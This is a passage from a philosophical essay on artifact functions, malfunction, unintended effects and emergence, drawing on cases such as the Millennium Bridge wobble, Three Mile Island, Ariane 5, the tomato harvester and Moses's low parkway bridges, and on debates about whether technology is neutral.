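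By 2013 she had changed her mind, and she now counts an effect as an artifact's proper function if producing it is part of the best explanation of how people have used and reproduced things of that type, even if those things don't actually produce it. By this criterion, amulets are for warding off spirits after all. *The Problem of Phantom Functions* (Holm 2017) defends her earlier view and argues that the new criterion conflicts with her account of prototypes. They do seem to conflict, because a can-opener has to work before its copies can acquire a proper function, while an amulet acquires one without ever working.

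### The four cases compared

The theorists themselves discussed only some of these cases, so several of the verdicts below come from applying their conditions to the others.

| Source of function | Bell's telephone | Failed can-opener | Amulet | Plate under flowerpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention of maker or user (Neander, Searle) | Hearing aid for Bell; talking at a distance for later users | Opening cans | Warding off spirits | Food, and now also catching water |
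| Authors' intention (Baker) | Hearing aid | Opening cans | Warding off spirits, though it cannot malfunction | Food |
| Maker's concept, which decides the kind (Thomasson) | A kind of hearing aid | A can-opener only if the maker largely succeeded | An amulet only if the maker largely succeeded | Still a plate |
| Direct and derived functions (Millikan) | First one a hearing aid; later copies for talking at a distance | Opening cans (derived) | Warding off spirits (derived) | Food |
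| Present contribution (Cummins) | Talking at a distance, within a network | Not opening cans | Not warding off spirits; perhaps calming the wearer | Catching water |
| Use plan (Houkes and Vermaas) | Depends on the plan: Bell's or the users' | Opening cans, if the inventor had good grounds | Probably none | Food; also catching water, if people pass on a justified plan |
| Proper and system functions (Preston, 2013) | Talking at a distance | None | First one none; later ones for warding off spirits | Food (proper), catching water (system) |
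| Selection history alone (Eaton) | Talking at a distance | None, unless it inherits one from earlier tools | Not warding off spirits; perhaps calming the wearer | Food |

Thomasson's judgments about the can-opener and the amulet depend on which features the maker had in mind. If the inventor thought of her can-opener mainly as a handle and a cutting wheel, she may have made a bad can-opener. If she thought of it essentially as something that opens cans, she probably hasn't made a can-opener at all.

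Eaton's row is uncertain for a different reason. She argues that even famous inventions modify existing things, and gives the example of a Frenchman who built a machine for recording sound some twenty years before Edison's phonograph. The philosophers' example requires the failed can-opener to be new, but it may also be a variation on older tools for opening cans, in which case it could have a function from them.

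### Malfunction

An artifact malfunctions only when it fails to do something it is supposed to do. A refrigerator with a dead motor no longer cools the milk or warms the kitchen, but only the loss of cooling is a malfunction, because the refrigerator is supposed to cool milk and merely happens to warm the kitchen.

Malfunction requires a standard for what an object should do, as well as a fact about what it does. Eaton gives the example of a spoon with a hole in it, which is a bad spoon but can still be used to scrub pots. Someone who knew only what the object could do would have no reason to call it broken. The philosopher Christopher Boorse was willing to say that a broken artifact has no function until someone repairs it, and Eaton asks what "repair" could then mean. People repair a thing by restoring its ability to do what it is for, so it must have been for something while it was broken.

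What an artifact usually does doesn't determine its function. Eaton cites a survey which found that only one in ten paper clips ever holds papers together, and that three in ten get lost. Most fire extinguishers never put out a fire, and most shotgun pellets hit nothing. Defining function as what a thing does in normal conditions doesn't solve the problem, because a fire is not a normal condition in a kitchen. If "normal" instead means "appropriate", one has to know already what the thing is for.

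*Artifacts* (Koslicki 2018) describes Baker's two conditions for a malfunction. It must be physically possible to perform the function, and a competent person must be operating the artifact in the conditions its makers intended. A car that has run out of petrol is therefore not malfunctioning, nor is a machine with an untrained operator. By the first condition, neither an amulet nor a perpetual motion machine can malfunction. The failed can-opener can, as long as its design was physically possible.

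The standard differs by theory. Baker's is what the artifact's authors intended, and Eaton's is what people selected earlier examples for. Holm objects to Preston's 2013 criterion partly because he thinks it can't provide a standard. Cummins has no such standard, so for him a part that stops contributing has simply lost that function.

Artifacts can harm people without malfunctioning. The latches on old refrigerators held the door shut, as they were supposed to, while children suffocated inside. An LED traffic signal that stays covered in snow is not broken, unless melting snow had become one of the functions of traffic signals. An investigator who looks only for parts that malfunctioned will miss effects like these.

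### Can makers and users both be wrong?

In most of these theories, either the people who make an artifact or the people who use and copy it have authority over what it is. Koslicki argued in 2023 that neither group should have final authority.

She begins with makers' intentions. If Bell intended his telephone to be a hearing aid and the prototype worked as one, then on theories like Baker's and Thomasson's he invented a kind of hearing aid, and every later telephone that people made as the same kind of thing is a hearing aid too. That seems wrong. Hilary Kornblith imagines a similar case with carabiners, the metal clips that climbers use. If the inventor wanted them for one purpose and everyone since has used them for another, the fact that he made them would not settle what they are for.

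Koslicki considers several ways to defend the view that makers' intentions determine an artifact's function. One is to say that Bell intended only something general, a device for turning sound into electrical signals, but by assumption he intended something more specific. Another is to say that users added a second function to the one he intended. Today's hearing aids would then also be telephones, and would be closer to what Bell had in mind than telephones are. A third is to let users' intentions count in some cases, but this gives no rule for cases where users and makers disagree.

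The reply Koslicki takes most seriously comes from Simon Evnine (2022), who argues that an artifact has what he calls its historicity essentially. On Koslicki's account, this consists of the past and present facts about the artifact that people can be expected to know and find salient. Counter-use is use by a community that rearranges this historicity, and Evnine thinks it brings a numerically distinct object into existence. Koslicki illustrates the idea with a slur. If the people it was aimed at start using it without contempt, and the practice catches on, there are now two words with the same spelling. Similarly, Bell made a hearing aid called a telephone, and the people who used it for long-distance conversation created another kind of thing with the same name. On this view, makers keep their authority because those users are the makers of the second kind.

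Evnine's reply is ingenious, but it implies that a telephone could become a different object, or share its place on the table with one, without anyone changing any of its parts. Evnine also treats counter-use as deliberate, but the first people to ring a friend in another town probably weren't trying to overturn the norms for using hearing aids. They may just have found it handy. The same goes for someone who puts a plate under a flowerpot.

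Intentionalists also have difficulty explaining when an intention fails. Nobody can turn a pen into a thermometer by declaring it one, and Koslicki asks in her 2018 chapter why the pen doesn't become a broken thermometer. Intentionalists accept that a broken artifact still belongs to its kind. Some also accept that a person can make an artifact without altering the material, as when someone finds a piece of driftwood and makes it a bench. Together, these claims seem to allow the pen to count as a broken thermometer, unless something about the pen itself rules that out.

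Koslicki thinks appealing to users works no better. Preston says the failed can-opener has no function, but Koslicki replies that it is then unclear what kind of thing it is. If it isn't a can-opener, there seems to be nothing else for it to be.

Koslicki's main case is the amulet, because its makers and users agree and are both mistaken. The can-opener failed for mechanical reasons and might have worked with different parts, but no choice of parts would make an amulet work, because there are no spirits to ward off. Yet on Preston's 2013 theory, warding off spirits is the amulet's proper function as long as that function best explains the practice. Evnine says in a 2016 book that the first amulet counts as an amulet if its maker believes it works and the belief is fairly widely shared around her. So neither can say that the whole community has misclassified its amulets. Koslicki thinks this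 must at least be possible, and suggests that the objects might really be jewellery. She compares them to holy water, which is ordinary water if blessing it gives it no special powers.

One objection is that a museum curator can label something an amulet without believing in spirits, and the label seems correct. Koslicki replies that how people use the word doesn't settle whether it names a real kind of artifact. That is true, but the curator's label isn't based on a false belief. The curator means that people made the object as protection against spirits, and they did. Although the wearers are wrong about what the amulet can do, it is less clear that they are wrong about what it is for.

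Koslicki would rather start from the object and its capacities, including those it could acquire. Someone who has never learned the violin can't play it now but could learn. Similarly, a failed can-opener could acquire the capacity to open cans if someone repaired it, and this may be what makes it a can-opener. Koslicki offers this only as a sketch, and she admits that it has to distinguish a screwdriver's function from the other things it can do, such as serve as a weapon. There also seems to be a risk of circularity. With enough work, one could turn a screwdriver into a can-opener too, so the repairs have to be compatible with what the object essentially is, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

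### What a thing is for and what it does

All these philosophers could agree on every physical fact about the four objects. The failed can-opener slips off the rim of the can. The plate holds water because it has a glaze and a raised edge, and an unglazed clay plate would let some water seep through. A telephone carries speech because its parts turn sound into an electric current and a wire connects it to another telephone. Someone who switched from Baker's theory to Cummins's would change her mind about whether the plate is for catching water, but she would still expect it to keep the windowsill just as dry.

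Whether an artifact can have a function that nobody intended depends on the theory of function. Baker's theory rules it out, Cummins's easily allows it, and Eaton's also allows it, as with the shell in the pots. Whether an artifact can have an effect that nobody intended does not depend on the theory, because its effects come from its constitution and surroundings, regardless of which effects we call functions. We can use a theory of function to decide which of those effects to judge the artifact by.

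Money need not be an exception. You can buy bread with a banknote only if people accept it as money, but their acceptance is part of the note's surroundings. You can also buy bread with a good forgery if the baker doesn't notice that it's fake.

Functions have an indirect influence, because people treat things according to what they think those things are for. They hang amulets round their necks and put plates in the dishwasher, which affects the conditions the objects are exposed to but doesn't give them new capacities. Edison's phonograph could play back a song before anyone had settled that it was for music.

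## Why do artifacts do more than their designs specify?

A design describes only some of an artifact's properties. The drawings for a wooden chair specify its measurements, joints and timber, but not that it will burn, float, or creak when somebody leans back. The chair does all of this anyway because it has every property of the wood and the joints, including those that nobody wrote down.

### Forces the builder did not make

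Vogel (2003), in *The Nature of Artifacts*, argues that there is always more to an artifact than its maker intended, and that building one means using forces that go beyond the builder. A mason, for instance, mixes mortar and puts it between the bricks, then waits for it to set through a chemical reaction that nobody designed. Vogel was replying to Eric Katz, an environmental philosopher who objects to restoring damaged landscapes because he considers a restored landscape an artifact and no longer natural. Vogel thinks Katz ties artifacts too closely to their makers' intentions.

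His 2015 book, *Thinking Like a Mall*, extends the argument to a shopping centre in Columbus, Ohio, which opened in 1989, lost its shops and closed twenty years later. Nobody had planned this decline, although people had planned the building in detail.

The argument moves rather quickly from using forces one did not design to getting results one did not intend. The mason relies entirely on a reaction she did not design, and she gets the solid wall she wanted. Unintended effects arise only because the reaction does other things as well. Setting cement gives off heat, which can crack a large mass of concrete. The engineers of the Hoover Dam did not intend this heat but foresaw it, and they ran cold water through pipes in the concrete to carry it away.

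The argument shows that every artifact has some effects its builder did not aim at, since no material has only the properties the builder wants. But this is as true of a paper clip, which conducts electricity, as it is of a nuclear reactor, so the argument can't explain why one footbridge sways and another doesn't. It also gives no reason to expect the extra effects to be large, harmful or hard to foresee. Vogel didn't need it to do either, since he wanted to show that a restored landscape is more than an expression of human will, and to encourage some humility in people who build things.

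### Side effects put to work

In his 1958 book *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon described how engineers deal with these extra effects. One of his examples is the air-cooled engine. Designers of early engines put fins on the cylinder head only to cool it. In later engines the fins also act as ribs that stop the head from bending under gas pressure, so the head can be thinner.

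Simondon calls this development concretisation. In what he calls an abstract machine, each part has one job, and the designer must protect the other parts from its side effects. In a concrete machine, the parts' side effects help other parts work. He also describes a turbine, designed by the engineer Jean Guimbal, that sits inside a water pipe with its generator. A generator small enough to fit there would overheat in open air. In the pipe, oil carries its heat to the casing, and the water that drives the turbine carries the heat away.

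Concretisation can also happen unnoticed, as it did with the old traffic-signal bulbs, which also melted snow. The more jobs a part does, the more its replacement has to do, and an engineer can't check a replacement against a job that nobody has written down.

### Brittle steel, stuck valves and a fast rocket

An artifact can do more than its design specifies because of its materials. In January 1943 a new American tanker, the *Schenectady*, broke almost in half while lying in calm water at a dock in Oregon. Its steel was strong enough in ordinary conditions, but that kind of steel becomes brittle in the cold, which the specifications of the time did not cover. Welding the hull's plates together rather than riveting them made matters worse, because a crack could run from one plate into the next instead of stopping at an edge.

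Artifacts can also do more than their designs specify because their parts interact. The best-known account of this is *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow. He calls a system interactively complex if its parts affect one another in unplanned or unfamiliar ways that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. He calls it tightly coupled if there is so little slack between its parts that a problem in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in one course can usually wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow expects the worst trouble in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power stations.

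His main example is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left the valves in their pipes closed after maintenance. Heat built up in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to let out pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. All this took about 15 seconds. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. During that time, a misleading gauge led the operators to believe that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

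Each of these faults was fairly ordinary, and the plant could have survived most of them separately. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because he thinks they follow from the way the system is organised, even if they are rare. The valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was a safety device, and Perrow also warns that such devices add parts, and with them more possible interactions.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that the accident had a simpler explanation in poor management, which a company can improve without changing its reactor. A relief valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Hopkins seems right about this sequence, which people could have learned to recognise. But Perrow's claim is about the number of possible sequences, and learning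 one doesn't reveal the others. A more serious weakness is that Perrow offers no measure of complexity or coupling, so it is hard to test whether systems with more of both have more of these accidents.

An artifact can also encounter conditions outside the range its designers had in mind. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance unit used software from an older rocket, Ariane 4. The software stored a figure related to horizontal speed in a space that could hold nothing above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the figure exceeded that limit and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason. Neither unit had a broken part. The software had always been disposed to fail on a number that large, but no earlier flight had produced one.

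### A footbridge over the Thames

London's Millennium Bridge, a very flat suspension bridge for pedestrians, opened on 10 June 2000. It is 333 metres long and has three spans. Two engineers from Arup, which engineered the bridge, described the opening in the *Ingenia* article *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*. Up to 100,000 people crossed that day, with as many as 2,000 on the bridge at once. When large groups crossed, the deck swayed sideways until many of them had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. The sway died down whenever people left or stood still. The bridge's owners closed it on 12 June.

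The bridge held the crowd's weight and moved up and down as the engineers had predicted, but they had not expected it to move sideways. People push alternately left and right as they walk, with only about a tenth of the force they exert downwards. Engineers had assumed that these pushes would mostly cancel out in a crowd walking out of step.

Other bridges had already swayed this way. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, count at least 30, including a German footbridge reported in 1972. A 1975 film shows the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge, swaying under a crowd of demonstrators. But according to Ingenia, practising engineers knew of few of these cases, and nobody had measured the force involved. The sway was therefore easier to foresee than the effect of refrigerator coolants on the ozone layer,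 but harder to foresee than the danger of a latch that opens only from the outside.

### How many walkers it takes

Arup's engineers measured the force by having people walk on moving platforms and on the bridge itself. On average, walkers pushed in the direction the deck was already moving, and they pushed harder when it moved faster. Damping, the friction that brings a swaying structure to rest, also grows with speed but acts against the motion. So each walker cancels a little of the bridge's damping. Once enough people are walking to cancel all of it, any small sway grows.

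Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, reported the research. Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give the resulting formula for the critical number of walkers, N, in a slightly more general form:

N = 4πcfM / µk

- M is the modal mass, the mass that takes part in a particular pattern of sway, with more weight given to the parts that move furthest.
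- f is the number of sways per second.
- c is the damping, as a fraction of the amount that would stop the bridge from swinging back and forth at all.
- k is a walker's average sideways push for each metre per second of deck speed. Low and Burnton suggest 300 newton-seconds per metre.
- µ allows for the fact that people near a pier have little effect on the sway. It is 0.5 for a crowd spread evenly along a span that bends in a simple curve.

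The numerator, 4πcfM, is the bridge's damping, and µk is the amount that one walker takes away. The size of the sway does not appear in the formula because, as Low and Burnton explain, doubling the sway quadruples both the energy the walkers put in and the energy the damping removes, so the balance stays the same.

In their simulations, Belykh and colleagues use a modal mass of 113,000 kilograms, a frequency of about 1.04 sways per second, which is close to that of the north span, and damping of 29,251 newton-seconds per metre. Dividing 29,251 by 150 (0.5 times 300) gives a critical number of 195 walkers. But these figures imply that c is about 2 per cent, and Newland reports in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* that the original damping was typically 1 per cent or less. With c at 1 per cent, the critical number falls to 98.

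The actual number was between the two. Newland, who advised the bridge's main funding body, describes a test in which engineers gradually added walkers to the north span. The sway increased only slightly until 166 people were walking, and then grew so violently that the engineers stopped the test. The span can hold perhaps 700 people.

The formula gives roughly the right answer only if the designer knows how much damping the bridge has. Low and Burnton warn that designers are unlikely to know this with much confidence. They suggest that much of the damping in a steel bridge may come from impurities in the metal, which a drawing of the bridge would not show. Steelmakers have been removing these impurities, so purer steel may be making bridges sway more easily.

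Arup considered making the bridge stiffer. Pedestrians can make a bridge sway sideways only at frequencies below about 1.3 sways per second, because they can't normally walk fast enough to exceed that. The slowest sway of the centre span was 0.49 per second, so it would have had to become nearly three times as fast. Since frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, the bridge would have had to be about nine times as stiff, and stiffer still to allow for the weight of the extra structure.

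They chose to add damping. According to Newland, they fitted 37 viscous dampers, which turn movement into heat by forcing it through a fluid, and more than 50 tuned absorbers, most of them a precaution against vertical bouncing. They aimed to raise the sideways damping to between 15 and 20 per cent. The critical number of people is proportional to damping, so raising damping from 1 to 15 per cent makes that number fifteen times as large, far more than the spans can hold. On 30 January 2002, 2,000 people walked across the bridge three times at different speeds. It typically moved less than a sixth as much as the agreed limits allowed.

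### Walking out of step

Ingenia explains the walkers' push by synchronisation. A few people happen to step together and the deck moves slightly. Others find it more comfortable to walk in time with the deck, so their pushes add up, the deck moves further, and still more people fall into step. Textbooks adopted this account as a standard example of how order can arise in a crowd without a leader.

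Belykh and colleagues argue that a crowd can make a bridge sway without anyone falling into step. Suppose two people put a foot down at the same moment, one the left foot and the other the right, so that their sideways pushes cancel. While both feet are on the deck, the bridge moves a little to the left. One person's leg is now more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans more and pushes sideways more. The pushes no longer cancel, and the net push is to the left, the direction the bridge is moving. Over many steps and many people, these net pushes add energy to the sway.

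They derived a formula for the critical number of walkers that, like Arup's, divides the bridge's own damping by the average damping each walker removes. They then simulated up to 275 walkers stepping on to the bridge one at a time, using three models in which walkers could not synchronise, could synchronise weakly, or had a strong tendency to synchronise. In every model the sway began to grow when the total damping fell below zero, and any synchronisation came afterwards.

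Some evidence from real bridges suggests that a crowd can make a bridge sway without walking in step. Instruments on the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol recorded a crowd causing two patterns of sway at once, neither in time with the average walking pace. Researchers estimated from video of a Japanese bridge that at most a fifth of the crowd was in step. The best-known film of the Millennium Bridge shows heads and shoulders moving together, but people on a moving deck could sway like that without putting their feet down at the same time.

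The dispute isn't completely over. Belykh and colleagues call the synchronisation story "wildly inaccurate", but their own explanation depends on how people keep their balance. Walkers add energy to the sway if they place their feet according to their speed relative to solid ground, but can take energy out of it if they go by their speed relative to the deck. The few experiments on this give some support to the first possibility. The test with 166 walkers can't settle the matter because, as Newland reports, the engineers had told people to walk at the pace that matched the sway. There is good evidence that a bridge can become unstable without synchronisation, but how much synchronisation contributed on the opening day is less certain, since apparently nobody recorded where people were putting their feet.

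Whether people must fall into step to make a bridge sway dangerously matters to designers. If they must, a bridge that swayed only 0.4 times a second would be safe, because hardly anyone would slow down that much. Belykh and colleagues think it would not be safe. Arup's engineers had already reached a similar conclusion after finding no lower limit in their tests to the frequencies that a crowd could excite.

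Both sides agree that the bridge's unusual appearance did not cause the wobble. John Macdonald, one of Belykh's co-authors, says so in the University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained*, and Dallard and colleagues found that any bridge with a slow enough sideways sway could wobble in the same way under a large enough crowd. Arup had an interest in reaching that conclusion about its own design, but the film from Auckland supports it. The bridge's constitution still mattered, because it includes the mass, stiffness and damping in the formula, and an ordinary-looking bridge with the same values would have swayed too.

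### Weak and strong emergence

Belykh and colleagues describe the sway as an emergent instability. Engineers often use "emergent" for anything a whole system does that its separate parts do not. Language model researchers use the word for abilities that appear only in larger models. Philosophers have tried to define it more exactly.

Mark Bedau proposed in 1997 that a property of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts, their interactions and the outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulating what happens step by step. In a 2006 paper, David Chalmers instead calls the behavior of a whole weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. A property of the whole is strongly emergent if even someone who knew everything about the parts and could reason perfectly would be unable to deduce it.

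Bedau illustrates weak emergence with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. All other cells die or stay dead. One pattern of just five cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down. People found that number by running the game, and nobody knows a quicker way to find it.

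A designer can specify an artifact's formal structure completely and still not know what follows from it. Conway chose every rule of the Game of Life, yet he could only suspect that no pattern in it could grow forever, and he offered 50 dollars to anyone who could prove him right or wrong. In 1970 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the money with a pattern that sends out an endless stream of smaller ones. The game's rules involve no physical materials that could add properties Conway hadn't chosen, so the forces beyond the builder that Vogel emphasises are not the only reason artifacts do more than their makers intend.

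The Millennium Bridge fits these definitions less neatly. Its sway was weakly emergent by Chalmers's definition in 2000, but may not be now that engineers expect it. The critical number of walkers may never have been weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, because a short formula gives it. The behavior of a particular crowd is a better candidate. Individual walkers can differ greatly from the average, and Belykh and colleagues ran many simulations to find out how much the results varied.

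If the sway were strongly emergent, even complete knowledge of the bridge and the walkers would not be enough to predict it. Nobody in the argument about the bridge has suggested that it is, and Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence.

In Lynne Rudder Baker's theory of artifacts, when a thing of one kind is in the right circumstances, a new thing with new causal powers comes into existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an octagonal piece of metal that becomes a stop sign and can then halt traffic, which a blank piece of metal cannot. This new power doesn't have to be strongly emergent, because someone who knew about the paint, the drivers and the traffic laws could work out that cars would stop.

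Peter Kroes, a philosopher of engineering, has asked whether an artifact's function is emergent. He describes technical artifacts as having a dual nature, with both a physical structure and a function that depends on human purposes. De Jong and De Haro (2025) build on his account in *Technological Understanding*. Someone with a complete physical description of a clock could predict every movement of its hands, but could not deduce that the clock ought to keep time. On this view, one can't deduce the function from the structure alone, but the clock's behaviour still follows from its parts.

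Designers can also intend emergent properties. A clock is designed to tell the time, though no single gear does so. Industrial plants are designed to be safe, and the engineer Nancy Leveson regards safety as an emergent property because an inspector can't tell from testing a valve whether the whole plant is safe.

### Surprise and coincidence

An effect can follow completely from an artifact's constitution and conditions and still surprise its designer. De Jong and De Haro partly explain why. They treat understanding an artifact as a skill, which includes anticipating what it will do in given circumstances. They adapt this from Henk de Regt, who thinks scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its typical consequences without exact calculation. A designer can therefore know the mass and stiffness of every part of a bridge and still be unable to anticipate how it will respond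 to a crowd. Arup's engineers acquired this skill during the summer of 2000, though the bridge had the same tendency to sway before they understood it.

Emergent effects that surprise a designer can be built into the design or arise by coincidence. At Three Mile Island, the closed valves and the stuck valve were unrelated faults that happened to coincide. Perrow may be right that a plant organised like that will eventually have some accident of this sort, but this one depended on that coincidence. The sway of the Millennium Bridge needed only a large number of people walking across it, which is the ordinary use of a footbridge.

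Chance may still have played a small part by determining when the bridge began to sway. Low and Burnton report that the instability did not always begin as soon as the number of walkers exceeded the critical value. Something had to trigger it, possibly the wind. But they advise designers to assume that there will always be a trigger, because one is bound to come along on a crowded bridge.

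## Do the tendencies lie in the artifact or in its use?

The Millennium Bridge swayed only when people walked on it, and Arup's engineers responded by changing the bridge rather than asking people to walk differently. With guns, many people attribute the harm to the user instead. *On Guns and other Devices* describes two opposed views. The American National Rifle Association maintains that guns don't kill people, people do, so only the user's purpose matters. Its opponents think that life in a country full of guns differs from life in a country with strict gun laws, whatever any individual owner intends.

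Philosophers usually discuss this by asking whether technology is neutral, a question that covers two issues. One is whether an artifact makes some outcomes more likely than others. The other is whether we can call the artifact itself good or bad for that reason. Someone can accept that guns make killings more likely and still deny that a gun itself can be bad.

### Machines and authority

The American political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known attack on neutrality in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and he makes two claims. The weaker claim is that people can settle a social question by choosing one design over another. The stronger claim is that some technologies, however people design them, require a certain form of authority or at least suit it much better than other forms.

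A Chicago factory illustrates the weaker claim. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who made reaping machines, spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his foundry. They made worse castings than the old process at a higher cost, and the factory stopped using them after three years. But unskilled workers could run them, and by then McCormick had used them to get rid of the skilled moulders who had organised a union.

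For the stronger claim, Winner draws on an 1872 essay by Friedrich Engels, who argued that a steam engine fixes the working hours in a cotton mill, and that the workers would have to keep to those hours even if a revolution made them the owners. Winner's own clearest example is the atom bomb, which he thinks needs a rigid chain of command under any government. He is more cautious about solar power, which its supporters thought would favour democracy because towns and households could run small installations themselves. Winner expected the result to depend on the equipment and institutions that people built, and the large solar farms that power companies now own suggest he was right.

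"Require" in these arguments usually means what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary if a given end is to be achieved. The historian Alfred Chandler argued that railways needed a hierarchy of managers because people wanted safe, regular and reliable trains. Winner grants that technology requires nothing in an absolute sense, and notes that a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, while the same ship in dock needs only a caretaker. Even the bomb would explode just as well without a chain of command, and the United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons only in the 1960s. The need for strict control comes from the bomb's destructive power together with the wish that nobody set it off without permission. Since nearly everyone shares that wish, it is easy to overlook that the need depends on it.

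### A machine for picking tomatoes

Winner's most useful example for thinking about unintended effects is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s onwards. The machine goes through a field once, cutting the plants off at the ground and shaking the fruit loose. The newer models that Winner describes also sort the tomatoes electronically into containers that hold up to 25 tons. Human pickers used to go through a field three or four times, taking only the ripe tomatoes each time. Researchers bred tougher varieties to withstand the shaking, but according to Winner these were less tasty.

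The harvester lowered the cost of picking by about $5 to $7 a ton, but it cost more than $50,000 to buy. A $50,000 machine costs $5 a ton if it picks 10,000 tons of tomatoes over its working life, but $50 a ton if it picks only 1,000. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s. By 1973 it had about 600, who together produced substantially more tomatoes than the 4,000 had. Mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the industry by the late 1970s.

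Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who had studied the case, cleared the developers of any wish to concentrate the industry in fewer hands. Winner instead blames decades of research at agricultural colleges that suited large farming businesses, giving them an advantage before anyone designed a harvester. A legal aid organisation representing farmworkers sued the university for spending public money on machines that helped a few private interests. The university answered that accepting this charge would mean giving up all research with any practical use. A state court partly agreed with the farmworkers in 1987, but an appeals court reversed the ruling two years later.

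Winner's figures don't separate the machine's effect from that of other changes in those years. The most important of these was probably the end of the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to American farms until Congress let it lapse at the end of 1964. Growers then had trouble finding pickers, and within about four years machines were harvesting nearly all of California's canning tomatoes. The shortage explains why growers wanted a machine so urgently, but small farms did so badly out of this one more because of its size and price. A small, cheap harvester might have saved as much labour and left many more farms in business, though nobody knows whether engineers could have built one.

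Winner gives another example of unplanned harm. In the 1970s, disabled Americans drew attention to the many buses, buildings and pavements that kept them out of public life. Hardly any designer had wanted to exclude them, but a flight of steps stops a wheelchair whether or not the architect thought about wheelchairs.

### Low bridges on Long Island

Winner's most famous example is an effect that somebody supposedly intended. Robert Moses, who built roads and parks in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, put some 200 low bridges over his parkways on Long Island. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, says Moses wanted to keep poor and black people, who normally travelled by public transport, away from places such as Jones Beach, his prized public park. Moses also vetoed a railway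 extension to the beach.

Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, disputes most of this. As far as he can tell, the claim about Moses's intention rests on two conversations that Caro had decades later, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick. Parkways across the United States banned buses and lorries, apparently with one exception near Washington, so Moses could hardly have let buses on to his. Raising the bridges would have been expensive and served no traffic, and people could reach the beaches by other roads.

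The case against Moses has since become somewhat stronger. The historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridges and reported in 2017 that those on Moses's Southern State Parkway averaged about nine feet of clearance, compared with a little over ten on two similar parkways north of the city. This is some evidence that Moses built unusually low on purpose, but weaker evidence that the difference kept anyone off the beach, since a twelve-foot bus would have had trouble on all three roads.

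Joerges concludes more broadly from the story that the power of built things comes from the rules about who may use them, and only rarely from their shape. I doubt this. A traffic ban and a low bridge can each keep buses off a road, and removing one changes nothing while the other remains. Joerges himself mentions reports of buses whose roofs were torn open when they tried to pass under one of the bridges. New York could also have repealed the ban quickly, but rebuilding 200 bridges would have taken years. So his evidence casts doubt on how much the bridges affected who swam at Jones Beach, but not on their tendency to stop tall vehicles.

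### Where is the value in a girder?

The view that technology is neutral is more common among the public than among philosophers. Heyndels noted in 2023 that explicit philosophical defences of it are hard to find, and named Pitt (2014) as the one clear exception. *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* argues that artifacts neither have nor contain values. For Pitt, a value is a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act, and an artifact can't endorse anything. The plans of one of Moses's overpasses contain measurements and materials, but no values. If Moses wanted to keep poor people off the beach, that value belonged to him and not to the overpass.

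This position is easier to defend than the slogan in Pitt's title suggests, because it allows that artifacts influence what happens. A defender of neutrality can grant that low bridges stop buses and that expensive harvesters give large farms an advantage. She only has to deny that bridges or harvesters favour anything in the way a person does.

The tomato harvester does not refute the neutrality thesis in this form. No part of the machine contains a preference for large farms, and the people involved had their own values. The university valued efficient farming, the growers valued profit, and the canners wanted a steady supply of tomatoes.

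The slogan does much worse with the tomato harvester. When someone commits a murder with a gun, we can trace the death to a person who meant to kill. The growers who bought harvesters meant to pick tomatoes and used the machines properly, yet the industry lost about 3,400 growers. Better intentions would not have helped much, because a grower who kept his pickers out of kindness would have had to compete with neighbours whose costs were $5 to $7 a ton lower.

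Even if the neutrality thesis is true, it doesn't free inventors of responsibility for what their inventions do. It only seems to, which is why inventors find it comforting, according to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Arsenic has no values, but anyone who puts it in wallpaper is still responsible for the result. Pitt's argument is about where values are located. It doesn't settle which effects an artifact tends to have or who should have thought about them.

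Kroes and Verbeek, in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, describe a traditional view that goes further than Pitt's. If only agents and their acts can be good or bad, then calling a gun bad is a category mistake, like calling a number heavy. So is calling it neutral, because that also treats the gun as something that can be judged morally.

### Dykes, knives and rifles

According to Heyndels, many critics argue that technology is not neutral because people built some technologies with particular values or immoral purposes in mind. *Can technology embody values?* (Kroes and van de Poel, 2014) gives the most developed version of this argument. On its account, an artifact embodies a value if its designed properties can contribute to that value, and can do so because somebody designed the artifact for it.

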